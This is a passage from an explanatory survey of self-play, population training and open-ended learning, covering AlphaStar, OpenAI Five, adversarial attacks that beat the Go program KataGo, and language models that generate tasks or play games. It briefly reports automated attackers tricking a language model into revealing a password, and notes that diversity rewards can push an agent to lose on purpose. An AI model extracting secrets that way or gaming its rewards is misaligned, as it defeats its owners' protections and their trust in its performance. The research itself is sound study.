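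Vinyals and colleagues tested parts of the design in a simplified setting with one map and one of the game's three races. Main agents trained without exploiters reached an Elo rating of 1,540 against a separate set of test opponents. Adding main exploiters raised this to 1,693, and then adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. They also compared four ways for main agents to choose opponents.

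| Opponents | Elo rating | Lowest win rate against a past version, averaged over training |
|---|---|---|
| Latest version only | 1,519 | 46% |
| All past versions equally | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions, favouring those that often win | 1,273 | about 70% |
| Half latest version, half past versions that often win | 1,540 | about 70% |

The half-and-half mixture combined the strength of plain self-play with the better memory of the other two methods. It beat plain self-play by only 21 Elo points, so in this test the exploiters added far more strength than the stored opponents.

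Over the full run, the league's equilibrium put most of its weight on recent players, which is evidence against cycling. The main exploiters also did worse over time, which suggests that the main agents became harder to exploit. The ranked games couldn't confirm this because the human players didn't know whom they were facing and couldn't study the program over repeated games. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* later reported that exploiters trained to pursue specific goals were much better at finding weaknesses than AlphaStar's, so the original league had probably missed some.

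OpenAI Five, which played the five-a-side game Dota 2, used a simpler arrangement and trained without human games. According to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), it played 80% of its games against its latest version and 20% against past versions to limit forgetting, which the paper calls "strategy collapse".

Each past version *i* had a quality score *q*ᵢ, and versions with higher scores appeared more often. When the current agent beat one, the program lowered its score:

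*q*ᵢ ← *q*ᵢ − 0.01/(*Np*ᵢ)

Here *N* is the number of past versions and *p*ᵢ is the chance of choosing version *i*. Dividing by *p*ᵢ gives each defeat more weight if the program rarely chooses that version. Old versions soon dropped out of use when the agent improved quickly, but it kept playing against a wide range of them when it improved slowly. Human players still found ways to exploit OpenAI Five, as Czarnecki and colleagues mention.

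### When diversity does not help

Because a population may need many styles of play, several methods favour new agents whose pattern of wins and losses against the stored opponents is new. Yao and colleagues proved in 2023 that a population can become more diverse in this sense without getting any closer to equilibrium.

In one of their examples, the first player may use ordinary rock, paper and scissors or an improved version of each. An improved move gets the usual results against the other two types and also beats the ordinary version of its own type. The second player has only the ordinary moves, and has so far stored rock, paper and an even mixture of the two. The first player has stored ordinary scissors, improved rock and improved paper, and can add one of two strategies:

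| Candidate | Result against rock | Result against paper | Result against the even mixture | Average win the first player can then guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improved scissors | −1 | +1 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Half ordinary rock, half improved rock | +1/2 | −1 | −1/4 | 1/5 |

Improved scissors gets the same results as the ordinary scissors already in the store, so it counts as redundant under a measure based on results. The mixture of two rocks scores as more diverse because it produces a new pattern of results. But adding the mixture brings no benefit, because the first player could already guarantee 1/5 before adding anything. Improved scissors helps because it beats ordinary scissors, which the second player has not used yet. Rewarding unusual results may also encourage an agent to lose on purpose.

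Yao and colleagues instead reward a new policy for acting differently from every mixture of the stored policies. They proved that a response oracle with this reward stops only at an equilibrium. In Goofspiel, the resulting agents won about 62% of their games against three other response-oracle methods. The user still has to choose how much weight to give diversity relative to winning, and the best weight differed from game to game.

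### Opponents written by language models

A more recent approach has a language model write each agent as a program. In *Foundation Model Self-Play*, Dharna, Lu and Clune (2025) gave a model two competing programs and the result of their match, then prompted it to write a better one. Their simplest version stored one program per side. Their most successful version kept an archive of programs and prompted the model for something "interestingly new". A new program joined the archive if it differed enough from the most similar programs already there. Otherwise, it had to beat the most similar one to replace it.

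One experiment measured the quality and variety of the strategies in Car Tag, a game in which a pursuer chases an evader. The strategies were programs that ranged from simple rules to tree search and reinforcement learning. Both versions of the method produced strategies that outperformed strong human designs, so a large archive was not essential for reaching that level. In a second experiment, attackers tried to trick a language model into revealing a password. They broke through six increasingly strong defences, and the method could then fix the weaknesses they had found.

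The archive compares programs mainly by their text, but programs with different text may play alike. The models had also learned from human writing and code, so some of the variety may come from recalling known methods, with competition helping to select and refine them.

*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) used language models to evolve programs for Core War, a game in which programs share a computer's memory and try to make each other crash. Each new program trained against all the earlier ones. Over successive rounds, the programs became more robust in general, and separate runs converged on similar behaviour. The gain in robustness supports the idea that training against stored opponents produces general skill and not just counters to the latest rival. But the convergence may mean that the game has only a limited number of good strategies.

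### What a population costs

The number of matches grows with the square of the population. A population of 100 agents has 4,950 pairs, and AlphaStar's 900 players would have about 400,000. If each pair needed 288 games, as in Stanley and Miikkulainen's robot duel, 100 agents would require 1.4 million games. Games with more players need even more matches, since a three-player game with 100 policies per player has a million combinations. Lanctot and colleagues avoided the full table by training a fixed number of policies in parallel and estimating the mixtures as they went, which lost some accuracy.

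Each new agent also needs its own training run. *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026) is one attempt to reduce the amount of play this takes.

No method of choosing among stored opponents helps if training never finds a good opponent to store. When a response oracle finds nothing that beats the current mixture of opponents, the mixture may be an equilibrium, or the oracle's training method may have missed a winning strategy. Vinyals and colleagues give the example of a StarCraft II agent that has learned to fight with ground units. It does worse when it first builds aircraft because it doesn't know how to use them, so trial and error will almost never lead it through the thousands of steps needed to use them well. AlphaStar relied on human games to overcome this problem. In the simplified tests, an agent trained without any human data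 reached an Elo rating of 149, compared with 418 for the game's "very easy" built-in opponent.

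## Superhuman Go programs that lose to weak opponents

AlphaStar's exploiters looked for weaknesses in a program that was still training. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) looked for weaknesses in a finished program for Go, where self-play had seemed to work especially well. They trained an opponent against KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. The opponent won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, but was otherwise so weak that a novice could beat it.

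### Training against a frozen program

KataGo learned through self-play, with a method much like AlphaZero's. Its neural network can choose moves alone, at about the level of a weak professional, or it can guide a search. Researchers measure the search in visits, roughly the number of positions it examines before each move. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo outplays every human when it uses more than 128 visits per move.

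The attacker could only place stones or pass, like any other player. It started with random weights and played against a fixed copy of KataGo. It trained only on its own moves, so that it would learn to beat KataGo rather than imitate it. When the attacker searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers therefore needed to run that network on any position, but did not need to see its weights.

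A random network would lose almost every game against the finished KataGo and have little to learn from. The attacker therefore started against an early version without search and moved to a stronger one whenever its win rate passed a threshold. After it reached the latest version, the researchers increased KataGo's search in stages, up to 131,072 visits.

The first attacker won by getting KataGo to pass while KataGo was behind under the scoring rules in use, then passing as well, which ended the game. It won 99.9% of its games against KataGo without search, after training with 0.13% as much compute as KataGo. When Wang and colleagues barred KataGo from passing early, this attacker lost all 1,000 games. They then trained a second attacker against the patched program, and it found a more serious weakness that was present with or without the patch. The table gives the second attacker's results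 against unpatched KataGo.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

More search helps KataGo, but at ten million visits a single move takes more than an hour on a powerful home computer. Wang and colleagues also picked five positions from games that KataGo had lost at one million visits, each the last position in its game from which KataGo could still have won. With a billion visits, it still chose a losing move in all five.

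### A loop of stones

A player captures a connected group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The second attacker starts by placing a small group that looks lost. KataGo surrounds this group, and its own stones join up in a loop. The attacker slowly surrounds the loop from the outside and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. In one game the researchers analysed closely, someone with a few months of Go experience might have saved the stones.

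Wang and colleagues call this a cyclic attack because of the loop on the board. The name is unrelated to strategic cycles, so "loop attack" is less confusing.

David Wu, who created KataGo, suspects that the network passes information round the loop of stones, counts the same empty points several times, and so rates the group as very safe. The researchers found some support for this. When they broke a loop by changing one or two stones, without affecting who was winning or the best move, many versions of KataGo evaluated the position very differently.

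Other Go programs have the same weakness. Without further training, the attacker won 6% of its games against Leela Zero and 4% against ELF OpenGo, two programs that even the best humans almost never beat. People can use the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, learned it from game records and won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo bot on a public server, without help from a computer. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. With that advantage, a human professional would almost certainly beat anyone. Other players have since used the attack against several more programs.

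### Attacker, program and novice

The attacker is a poor Go player. A novice on the team beat it with both black and white. It then played more than 2,300 games on a public server and earned a rank of about 17 kyu, a beginner's rank. It chose its moves on the assumption that its human opponents would reply as KataGo would, but Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of humans would have helped it much.

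These results form a strategic cycle in which the attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats the novice, and the novice beats the attacker. Wang and colleagues present this cycle as a challenge to Czarnecki and colleagues' claim that cycles shrink as players get stronger.

This cycle does rule out the strictest form of that claim, the layered game, because KataGo would have to be in the same layer as a novice. But Czarnecki and colleagues never expected real games to fit that model exactly. Their looser claim is about strong players, and two of the three players in this cycle are weak.

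Pelrine's games suggest a cycle that would test the claim better, because all three players would be strong. He beats KataGo with the attack, KataGo beats professionals who do not know the attack, and those professionals would presumably beat him at ordinary Go. The cycle would disappear once the professionals learned the attack too.

Similarly, as the attacker got better at beating KataGo's later networks, it won less often against one of the earliest. An expert who studied the games thought that the early network made many unnecessary defensive moves, as human beginners do, some of which happened to save its stones.

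### Three defences and the attacks that beat them

Since December 2022, KataGo has started some of its self-play games from positions that contain loops, at first 0.08% of games and later a few tenths of a per cent. The original attacker soon stopped beating KataGo when KataGo used search. After the attacker trained further against the new KataGo, its win rate recovered to 47% at 4,096 visits, but its win rate against the old KataGo fell from 97% to 56%.

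In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later results of this defence and tried two others. Against the KataGo of December 2023, they found a new loop attack and an unrelated weakness, which the "gift attack" exploits. *Beyond the Board* (2024), a post by the research organisation FAR.AI, explains that in this attack KataGo gives up two stones for no good reason and then tries to recapture. A rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture, and a group of the attacker's stones that had seemed lost survives. KataGo's network receives a list of the moves that this rule forbids, so it had the necessary information.

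In February 2024, Wu added positions from both attacks to KataGo's training. By May, the loop attacker's win rate had fallen from 65% to 3%, and the gift attacker's from 91% to zero. Tseng and colleagues then trained another loop attacker, which built larger and longer loops and won most of its games against the May network.

Their second defence alternated between training a defender and training an attacker for nine rounds. In each round, the defender, a copy of KataGo, played 18% of its games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself, and then the attacker trained against the improved defender. The final defender won nearly all its games against the attackers it had trained against, but it often lost to the ninth attacker, which had trained against it. It also lost to a new attacker that had never played the earlier defenders.

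The third defence used a different type of network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, and Wu had suggested that this might make large loops hard to judge. Tseng and colleagues therefore used self-play to train a program built on a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The program reached the level of top human players but was also vulnerable to loop attacks.

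| Program under attack | Attack | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's training cost as a share of the program's |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 91% at 512 visits | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Loop | 65% at 4,096 visits, 27% at 65,536 | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger loop | 75% at 4,096 visits, 56% at 65,536 | 9% |
| After nine rounds | Loop, ninth attacker | 59% at 4,096 visits, 42% at 65,536 | 26% |
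| After nine rounds | Loop, fresh attacker | 81% at 512 visits, 4% at 4,096 | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Loop | 78% at 65,536 visits | 467% |

The last figure is high because the vision transformer had little training and because the figure includes all the attacker's earlier training. The attacker's extra training against the transformer took less compute than training the transformer itself.

Nobody appears to have published evidence in 2025 or 2026 that the weakness is gone. Tseng and colleagues did not test the larger and stronger networks that the KataGo project began releasing in May 2024. They cite a program that combines both types of network and was more robust, though still vulnerable, on a set of loop positions. It is therefore unknown whether today's KataGo would hold out against a newly trained attacker.

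### Would more training close the gap?

Such loops are very rare in normal play, so self-play may have given KataGo too few of them to learn from. This explanation also fits another weakness. Go programs have long struggled with a complicated opening called the flying dagger, and Wu fixed this in KataGo by adding positions by hand. The vision transformer trained without those positions, and the weakness seems to have returned, according to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the researchers' website of annotated games.

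The defences also show that training works against any attack that stays the same. Including a tiny share of loop positions in training was enough to stop the original attacker, and Tseng and colleagues found that such fixes took few resources compared with developing a new attack. They think training on a large enough collection of attacks might make a Go program fully secure.

Each fix stops only a narrow range of attacks. The successful loop attacks differ in the size and location of the loop and in the stones inside it, but these differences hardly matter to a human defender. KataGo still lost to a new variation after more than a year of training on loops. Producing more attacks also takes a lot of computing power. Over the nine rounds, the attackers used 18 times as much as the defenders.

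The evidence that attacks became harder is mixed. The original attacker needed about 1,200 days of computing on one graphics processor to win 94% of its games at 4,096 visits. Wang and colleagues guessed from a rough extrapolation that reaching 90% against the KataGo of May 2023 might take 10,000 such days. Yet the attacker that won 75% against the KataGo of May 2024 used fewer than 3,700 in total. The two networks have different designs, so the comparison is loose, but it gives no reason to think that ordinary training was about to remove the weakness.

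Other training methods might do better by discovering the loop attack without human help. Tseng and colleagues suggest response oracles, which train against a growing store of opponents, or the convergent learning rule of Perolat and colleagues, which researchers have since scaled up to Stratego. Nobody has yet shown that these methods would find the attack in full-sized Go.

### Is this a cycle at the top of the game?

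*Beyond the Board* raises the possibility that the weakness comes from the game's own strategic dynamics. If so, each defence might allow another attack, however long training continued. Consistent with this idea, the attacker that retrained against the new KataGo got worse against the old one.

The nine rounds of attack and defence mostly count against a simple cycle, in which old attacks would start to work again. Defenders usually beat all the earlier attackers, and attackers usually beat all the earlier defenders. The defenders' success may be partly accidental, because their training data happened to still contain games from every previous round. Each side improved against its past opponents, much as in an arms race, but the defender's progress did not protect it from a new attacker.

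Cycles in Go also cannot persist at perfect play, though KataGo is evidently far from that level. The experiments therefore show that a program can be far stronger than any human and still be part of a strategic cycle, but they do not show that training in Go must cycle indefinitely.

### Average strength and worst-case strength

The explanation that best fits the results is that self-play improved KataGo's average performance much more reliably than its worst-case performance. A program trained against itself gains little from judging loops correctly if its opponent never builds them on purpose. The fault also barely affects ordinary ratings. Suppose one opponent in a thousand is an attacker, and a program loses every game against attackers but wins 95% of its games against normal opponents. Its overall win rate is 94.9%, even though its exploitability is as high as it can be.

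More search makes KataGo both stronger against normal opponents and harder to attack. A perfect player would have both strengths, and Tseng and colleagues see no fundamental trade-off between them in Go. In an imperfect player, however, one can improve without much improvement in the other. The May 2024 version of KataGo was stronger than the one Wang and colleagues first attacked, but it still lost most of its games to an opponent suited to exploiting it.

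After nine rounds of defence, the program could beat the original attacker, but it lost 66% of its games to the undefended KataGo from which it had started. Some of this weakness may come from other changes to its training, which ran with several of KataGo's usual self-play settings switched off.

Professionals and amateurs had practised against KataGo and analysed games with it since 2019, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited its weakness with loops before their attacker did.

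## What open-ended growth requires beyond endless change

The attackers that beat KataGo kept finding new kinds of loop, but the one that played humans never got past a beginner's rank. Such novelty can continue for a long time without making any player much better at Go. *The challenge of accurate evaluation* similarly warns that training chess players against opponents that merely change over time doesn't guarantee overall progress.

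Change, novelty, complexity and capability are easy to confuse because they often rise together. Capability here means success against a wider range of opponents or on a wider range of tasks. Four invented learners show how the qualities can separate:

| Learner | Keeps changing | Keeps producing something new | Grows more complex | Grows more capable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cycles through rock, paper and scissors | yes | no | no | no |
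| Learns the combination of one new lock after another, forgetting the last | yes | yes | no | no |
| Adds another useless instruction to its program in each version | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Plays chess and searches one move deeper in each version | yes | yes | no | yes |

### Novel and learnable

The most precise recent definition comes from Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*. They consider a system that produces a sequence of artifacts, such as the successive policies of an agent in training, and an observer who tries to predict them. Let ℓ(*t*, *T*) be the observer's error in predicting artifact number *T* after seeing the first *t*. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

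- **Novelty.** For every *t* and every *T* > *t*, there is a later *T*′ with E[ℓ(*t*, *T*′)] > E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)]. However much the observer has seen, something less predictable is still to come.
- **Learnability.** For every *t* < *t*′ < *T*, E[ℓ(*t*′, *T*)] < E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)]. Seeing more of the sequence always makes a given later artifact easier to predict.

The rock-paper-scissors learner fails on novelty, because an observer who has spotted the cycle can predict every later move. The lock-combination learner fails on learnability if the combinations are random, because knowing a hundred of them doesn't help anyone guess the next. The useless instructions fail on novelty if they follow a rule, because the observer eventually learns it, and on learnability if they are random, because there is nothing to learn.

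But the definition concerns prediction and does not require improvement. An agent that got worse in increasingly surprising ways would also qualify, as long as each change made sense given the last. Hughes and colleagues let the observer decide which features are worth predicting, so usefulness counts only if the observer chooses features that reflect it. They warn that in a domain as broad as mathematics, an open-ended system might end up pursuing obscure theorems.

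Whether a system counts as open-ended can also depend on the observer. Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo as open-ended for expert human players, who can learn from its games but keep meeting policies that beat them. Someone who already knew the equilibrium strategy for Go would find nothing new in any version. An average player would be surprised by versions from early in training, but would eventually find the program's style too strange to learn from. Hughes and colleagues also acknowledge that amateurs can learn to beat programs of this kind, and conclude that novelty and learnability give "no guarantee of coverage". A program can therefore count as open-ended and still misjudge loops of stones.

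No experiment can confirm conditions that must hold for every *t*, so Hughes and colleagues also define open-endedness up to a time horizon. A system that passes this weaker test has not stalled by that horizon, but it could stall with more training.

### Stalling without going in circles

According to *Global progress in competitive co-evolution*, early attempts to evolve competing robots consistently ended in cycles. But cycling is only one of the four outcomes that Dawkins and Krebs listed for arms races. *Adversarial Coevolutionary Illumination* (2025) describes two ways a contest can stall. One side may collapse, or both may reach a stable equilibrium and stop innovating.

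Collapse leads to disengagement. Suppose the predators catch every prey within a second. All the prey score zero, so selection cannot favour one that turned in the right direction over one that stood still. Parents are then chosen effectively at random, and harmful mutations can build up. The predators all get the top score, so selection stops improving them too. Researchers can often prevent this by giving partial credit, as Simione and Nolfi did, or by starting with weaker opponents, as Wang and colleagues did.

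Sevan Ficici and Jordan Pollack wrote in 1998 about the other kind of stall, which researchers call a mediocre stable state. Two chess novices, for example, might both learn to exchange pieces and agree a draw, earning half a point each per game. A sharp attack would earn 0.7 points per game once mastered, but only 0.3 while the player is still learning it. If both players follow their immediate results, they will give up the attack and may go on drawing forever. Unlike the players of a solved game, they have a better strategy available, but every small step towards it lowers their scores.

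Finally, the players may exhaust the game. Two perfect players of noughts and crosses will always draw, because there is nothing left to discover.

Competing agents can produce steady, even results either because they have stalled at a mediocre level or because they have nothing left to learn from the game. Training a new opponent against a frozen player can sometimes distinguish the two cases. For example, the successful attacks on KataGo showed that there was more to learn about Go than it had learned through self-play.

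Changing the incentives might prevent some of these stalls. *Adversarial Coevolutionary Illumination* cites work from 2019 in which complexity grew more with a mix of cooperation and competition than with competition alone.

### Prey that improved by moving sideways

An experiment with digital organisms suggests that an arms race can be productive without continuing to escalate. *Behavioral Strategy Chases Promote the Evolution of Prey Intelligence* (Wagner, Zaman and colleagues, 2013) used Avida, a program in which the organisms are small pieces of code that live on a grid, eat, mutate and reproduce. A lineage spreads if its members gather enough food to copy themselves, and no formula scores them. Some organisms became predators when a mutation gave them an instruction to attack others.

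The researchers ran 30 populations with predators and 30 without, each for about 19,500 prey generations. They measured behavioural complexity as the share of an organism's actions that depended on information from its senses. This share reached 9.4% in prey that evolved with predators and 5.0% in prey that evolved without them. Adding physical barriers to the world had no detectable effect, so a more complicated landscape did not have the same effect as predators.

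Complexity did not rise throughout this apparent arms race. To track performance, Wagner and colleagues matched prey from different periods against predators from the middle of the same run. The attack rate fell steadily, from 0.94 for the earliest prey to 0.64 for the latest, even during long stretches when the prey's use of information hardly changed. In those stretches, the prey tried different combinations of moving and turning that were no more complex than the old ones.

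Wagner and colleagues call this a strategy chase. In their example, a grey moth that prefers grey trees is safer than one that prefers black trees, but its behaviour is no more complicated. A population can therefore improve without its behaviour becoming more complicated. The steady fall in attacks also counts against simple cycling, which should have made prey from some later periods easier to catch again. However, the predators in these matches came from the prey's own lineage, so the results show historical progress more clearly than global progress.

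The prey's new skills also helped them find food. Wagner and colleagues had each population that had evolved with predators compete against each that had evolved without them, in a world with no predators. The typical population from the first group ended up in the majority in 23.5 of its 30 contests, compared with 7 for the second. Its lead widened when food regrew at a quarter of the usual rate. When they blinded the prey to food, those that had evolved with predators lost about 10% of their fitness, while the others were hardly affected. Apparently the prey that evolved with predators had reused their methods for sensing and fleeing them to sense and approach food.

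This is better evidence of transfer than hide-and-seek produced, but the test was similar to what the agents had evolved doing. Both groups had foraged throughout their evolution in the same kind of world, so the presence of predators improved a skill the prey were already using.

The program also stopped predators from killing prey whenever the prey population fell below 700, to keep prey density consistent between runs. Without this rule, some of the races might have ended in extinction.

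### Generating environments as well as opponents

If agents can learn only so much from a game, an obvious remedy is to keep changing it. This would be an answer to the "problem problem", as long as nobody has to design each new environment by hand.

POET, introduced in 2019, trains a population of agents and gives each its own terrain to cross. The program gradually alters the terrains and periodically moves agents between them. A skill learned on one terrain can help an agent cross another, and Hughes and colleagues report that agents eventually crossed terrains that direct training could not solve. They expect POET to level off once an agent can cross every terrain its settings allow.

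Altering terrains raises the question of which ones are worth practising on. A program rewarded for making the learner fail would simply build impossible ones, which causes disengagement. PAIRED, which Michael Dennis and colleagues proposed in 2020, avoids this by training two agents, a protagonist and an antagonist, alongside an environment designer. The designer maximises an estimate of regret:

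regret = antagonist's score − protagonist's score

The antagonist tries to raise this difference and the protagonist tries to lower it. The invented scores below show how the designer chooses.

| Maze | Antagonist | Protagonist | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| No route to the exit | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Straight corridor | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Long winding route | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

The designer picks the winding route, which the antagonist has shown to be possible and the protagonist has not yet mastered. True regret compares the protagonist with the best possible agent, but PAIRED uses the antagonist as a stand-in. If both agents reach the same middling level, the estimated regret is zero in every maze, and the designer gets no signal for choosing between them. PAIRED can therefore also get stuck in a mediocre stable state.

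DeepMind's XLand project relied on scale, and its second version contains 25 billion task variants in a three-dimensional world. Training favours the tasks from which the agent, AdA, seems likely to learn most. AdA solved a widening range of tasks it had not trained on, but the novelty began to level off after about a month of training. A larger network and a larger set of tasks each widened the range of environments AdA could handle, so the plateau evidently had more than one cause. Hughes and colleagues think that with ten times the computing power, AdA would almost certainly no longer count as open-ended.

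### Evolving models and tasks together

Language models can describe tasks that nobody has listed in advance. *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (Dai, Meinardus and colleagues, 2026) presents AC/DC, a system that uses this ability to evolve a population of language models together with the tasks that test them.

The program starts with at least three models fine-tuned from the same base model, for example for code, mathematics and general instructions. To produce a new model, it subtracts the base model's weights from those of each of two parents, adds a weighted mixture of the differences to the base, and perturbs the result slightly. A separate large model, the "scientist", writes tasks with answers and scoring code. It makes a task harder if most of the population can solve it and easier if few can, or writes a new variant. Another model rejects tasks that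 are too similar to earlier ones, and the program removes tasks that no model can solve. The program then favours models that solve different tasks from those solved by better models.

After the run, Dai and colleagues selected three or eight models and tested them on standard benchmarks not used during the evolution. Their main measure was coverage, the share of questions that at least one of the selected models answers correctly. The table shows how far eight evolved models were ahead or behind, in percentage points.

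| Base model | General model asked eight times | Larger model asked once | GPT-4o asked once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 7B | −1.0 | +8.8 | +2.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +0.6 | +9.8 | +7.0 |
| Qwen3 14B | +1.5 | +9.5 | +10.7 |
| DeepSeek V1 7B | +7.0 | +12.7 | −7.7 |

The comparisons with the larger model and with GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, favor the evolved group because it had eight chances at every question. Asking one general model eight times is a fairer comparison. The group's average lead was then 2.0 points, nearly all of it due to DeepSeek V1. For the other three base models, the lead averaged 0.4. When the group had to settle on a single answer, it went from leading GPT-4o by an average of 3.0 points to trailing it by 7.2. Answer length may also explain some of the gains. AC/DC had selected models that answered within 512 tokens (short pieces of text), and the benchmark tests often marked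 answers wrong if they ran past 1,024.

The comparison most relevant to autocurricula is between evolving and fixed tasks. Eight models that evolved alongside their tasks had coverage 3.6 points higher than eight that evolved on a fixed set. Changing the tasks therefore helped, though Dai and colleagues acknowledge that merging mostly recombines what the starting models already knew.

### Choosing tasks by watching the agents

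In July 2026, Pantè and colleagues published a method meant to improve the choice of tasks rather than the supply. It gives a small video-interpreting model a recording of the agents' latest battle, their win rate and a list of earlier tasks. The model names the next task, and a text-matching program converts its answer into the closest valid one. The agents fought the game's built-in players, which were not learning.

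They tested it on team battles in StarCraft, with 12 maps for training and three held out. Each curriculum contained 16 tasks, with ten million steps of play on each. The agents then trained for another ten million steps on each held-out map. The table shows their final win rates, averaged over five runs.

| Held-out battle | No curriculum | Random tasks | Model given text only | Learning-potential scores | Model given video |
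|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 marines against 11 | 40% | 49% | 51% | 0–4% | 53% |
| 3 Stalkers against 4 Zealots | 4% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 84% |
| 3 Stalkers and 5 Zealots on each side | 16% | 59% | 21% | 0–3% | 76% |

With so few runs, the differences in the first row mean little, but video made a large difference in the second. Choosing tasks by learning-potential scores, which come from the same line of research as PAIRED, did worse than choosing at random. Pantè and colleagues note that such estimates can favour tasks that are too hard. However, all the methods used the same default training settings. Agents trained from scratch with settings tuned for each map beat the video method on two of the three maps, though finding those settings took about 100 times as much play per map as a whole curriculum.

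### Where the limit goes

The video method only selects tasks from a list of maps and doesn't create new ones, so it cannot go beyond that list. AC/DC has no such list, but how far it can go depends on the scientist model's knowledge. Hughes and colleagues argue that a model trained on fixed data cannot keep producing novelty forever for an observer that can model that data. They suggest the model might overcome this limit if it keeps building on earlier results and something outside it checks which new results are valid.

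AC/DC only partly meets those conditions. Its archive of tasks grows, and it runs code to score answers, but the scientist writes both the reference answers and the scoring code. Errors the scientist cannot recognise may therefore enter the training. But three expert reviewers judged 97.8% of a sample of 47 tasks correct, so this was not yet a serious problem at the difficulty AC/DC had reached.

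The rule against unsolved tasks prevents disengagement, but it excludes problems slightly beyond the current population's ability along with impossible ones, because both are unsolved. The models can then advance only through problems that at least one of them can already solve.

A judge of novelty also applies its own standards. The reviewers rated 69% of the sampled tasks as unlike standard benchmarks but only 38% as creative, although all had passed a process designed to exclude repetition. For ordinary benchmark questions the figures were 10% and 6%, so the scientist did produce less familiar material. A judge that never changes may keep accepting new variations of the kind it already recognises.

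So far, these systems have moved the limit on progress from the rules of a game to the generator of environments and its judge. This can help a great deal, because 25 billion tasks leave more to learn than six phases of hide-and-seek. Repeating a run that had levelled off, with a stronger scientist and nothing else changed, would directly test where the limit lies. Renewed progress would show that it was in the generator, while another plateau would suggest that it was in the learners. Dai and colleagues propose letting the evolved models take over as scientist, so that the source of new tasks could improve along with the models that solve them.

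## Language models that set problems for themselves

In Dai and colleagues' system, a separate large model wrote the tasks and the evolving models only solved them. Since 2025, many researchers have had language models create their own training challenges, in two main ways. In the first, two copies of a model play a zero-sum game, so the challenge comes from the opponent. In the second, called challenger-solver training, one model, or one role of a model, sets problems and another learns to solve them.

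Both aim to relieve a shortage of training problems. Developers usually improve a model's reasoning through reinforcement learning on problems with known answers, such as mathematics questions and programming exercises, and people have to collect those problems.

### Games against a copy

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained language models on three text games: noughts and crosses, Kuhn poker (a bluffing game with three cards) and a simple negotiation. One network played both sides, and a prompt told it which side it was on. At each turn, it wrote out its reasoning and then its move. It received 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, and no reward during the game.

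Raw results are misleading when one side of a game has an advantage. Liu and colleagues correct for this by subtracting a running average of past results, kept separately for each game and each side. If the player who moves first in noughts and crosses averages +0.4, a win for that player counts as +0.6 instead of +1, and a loss as −1.4 instead of −1. Without this correction, the models eventually stopped writing out their reasoning, and their mathematics scores collapsed.

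After 400 training steps, Liu and colleagues tested the models on six sets of mathematics problems and two tests of science and general knowledge. For comparison, they trained the same models to imitate 25,000 winning games played by Qwen3-32B, a larger model. The table gives average scores over the eight tests.

| Starting model | Before training | After imitating games | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
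| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

Training on games improved mathematics scores, although the games contained no mathematics problems. The transfer was much larger than in the hide-and-seek agents, but these models had already been trained on a lot of mathematics before they played any games.

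What carried over from the games to mathematics is less clear. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to look for three habits of reasoning in 290 games and 46,792 mathematics solutions. Late in training, the models worked through separate cases in 72% of games and 71% of solutions, and calculated expected values in 78% of games but only 28% of solutions. This is consistent with the models carrying habits over from games to mathematics, but the same training could also have encouraged the habits separately in each.

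Part of the improvement may come from the models learning to give a usable answer at all. The first three models in the table were base models, which have learned to predict text but have had little training in answering questions. They gained 8 to 10.5 points, while the two models with more training gained 2.0 and 1.4. Before self-play, Qwen3-4B-Base won 17.5% of its games of noughts and crosses against Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, while a player choosing moves at random won 24.5%. After training on noughts and crosses alone, its win rate at Pig, a dice game, rose from 0.2% to 97.6%, a change large enough to suggest that it had been failing to give usable answers.

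Training on Kuhn poker alone raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average score to 43.4, nearly as much as training on all three games together did. A three-card game has few strategies to discover, so an endless series of new challenges cannot explain most of the gain.

### Did the opponent have to improve?

Liu and colleagues also trained models against opponents that did not learn. Playing against random opponents did not improve reasoning. Playing against fixed language models, including Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, helped at first, but the gains levelled off below those from self-play. This supports the idea that an adapting opponent has benefits beyond practice at the game.

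The researchers also offer win rates as evidence. The model that trained against Gemini won none of its games at step 16 and 62.5% at step 384. They interpret this as the model learning to exploit a fixed opponent. The self-play model won 52.3% of games against the version of itself from 16 steps earlier, and still won 50.9% near the end. Because of the Red Queen effect, an even score cannot show continued improvement, so the benchmark scores are better evidence.

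The main results also include no comparison with reinforcement learning on ordinary mathematics problems, so they show that training on games can improve a model's mathematics, but not that a developer who has mathematics problems to train on should use games instead.

### One round of setting and solving

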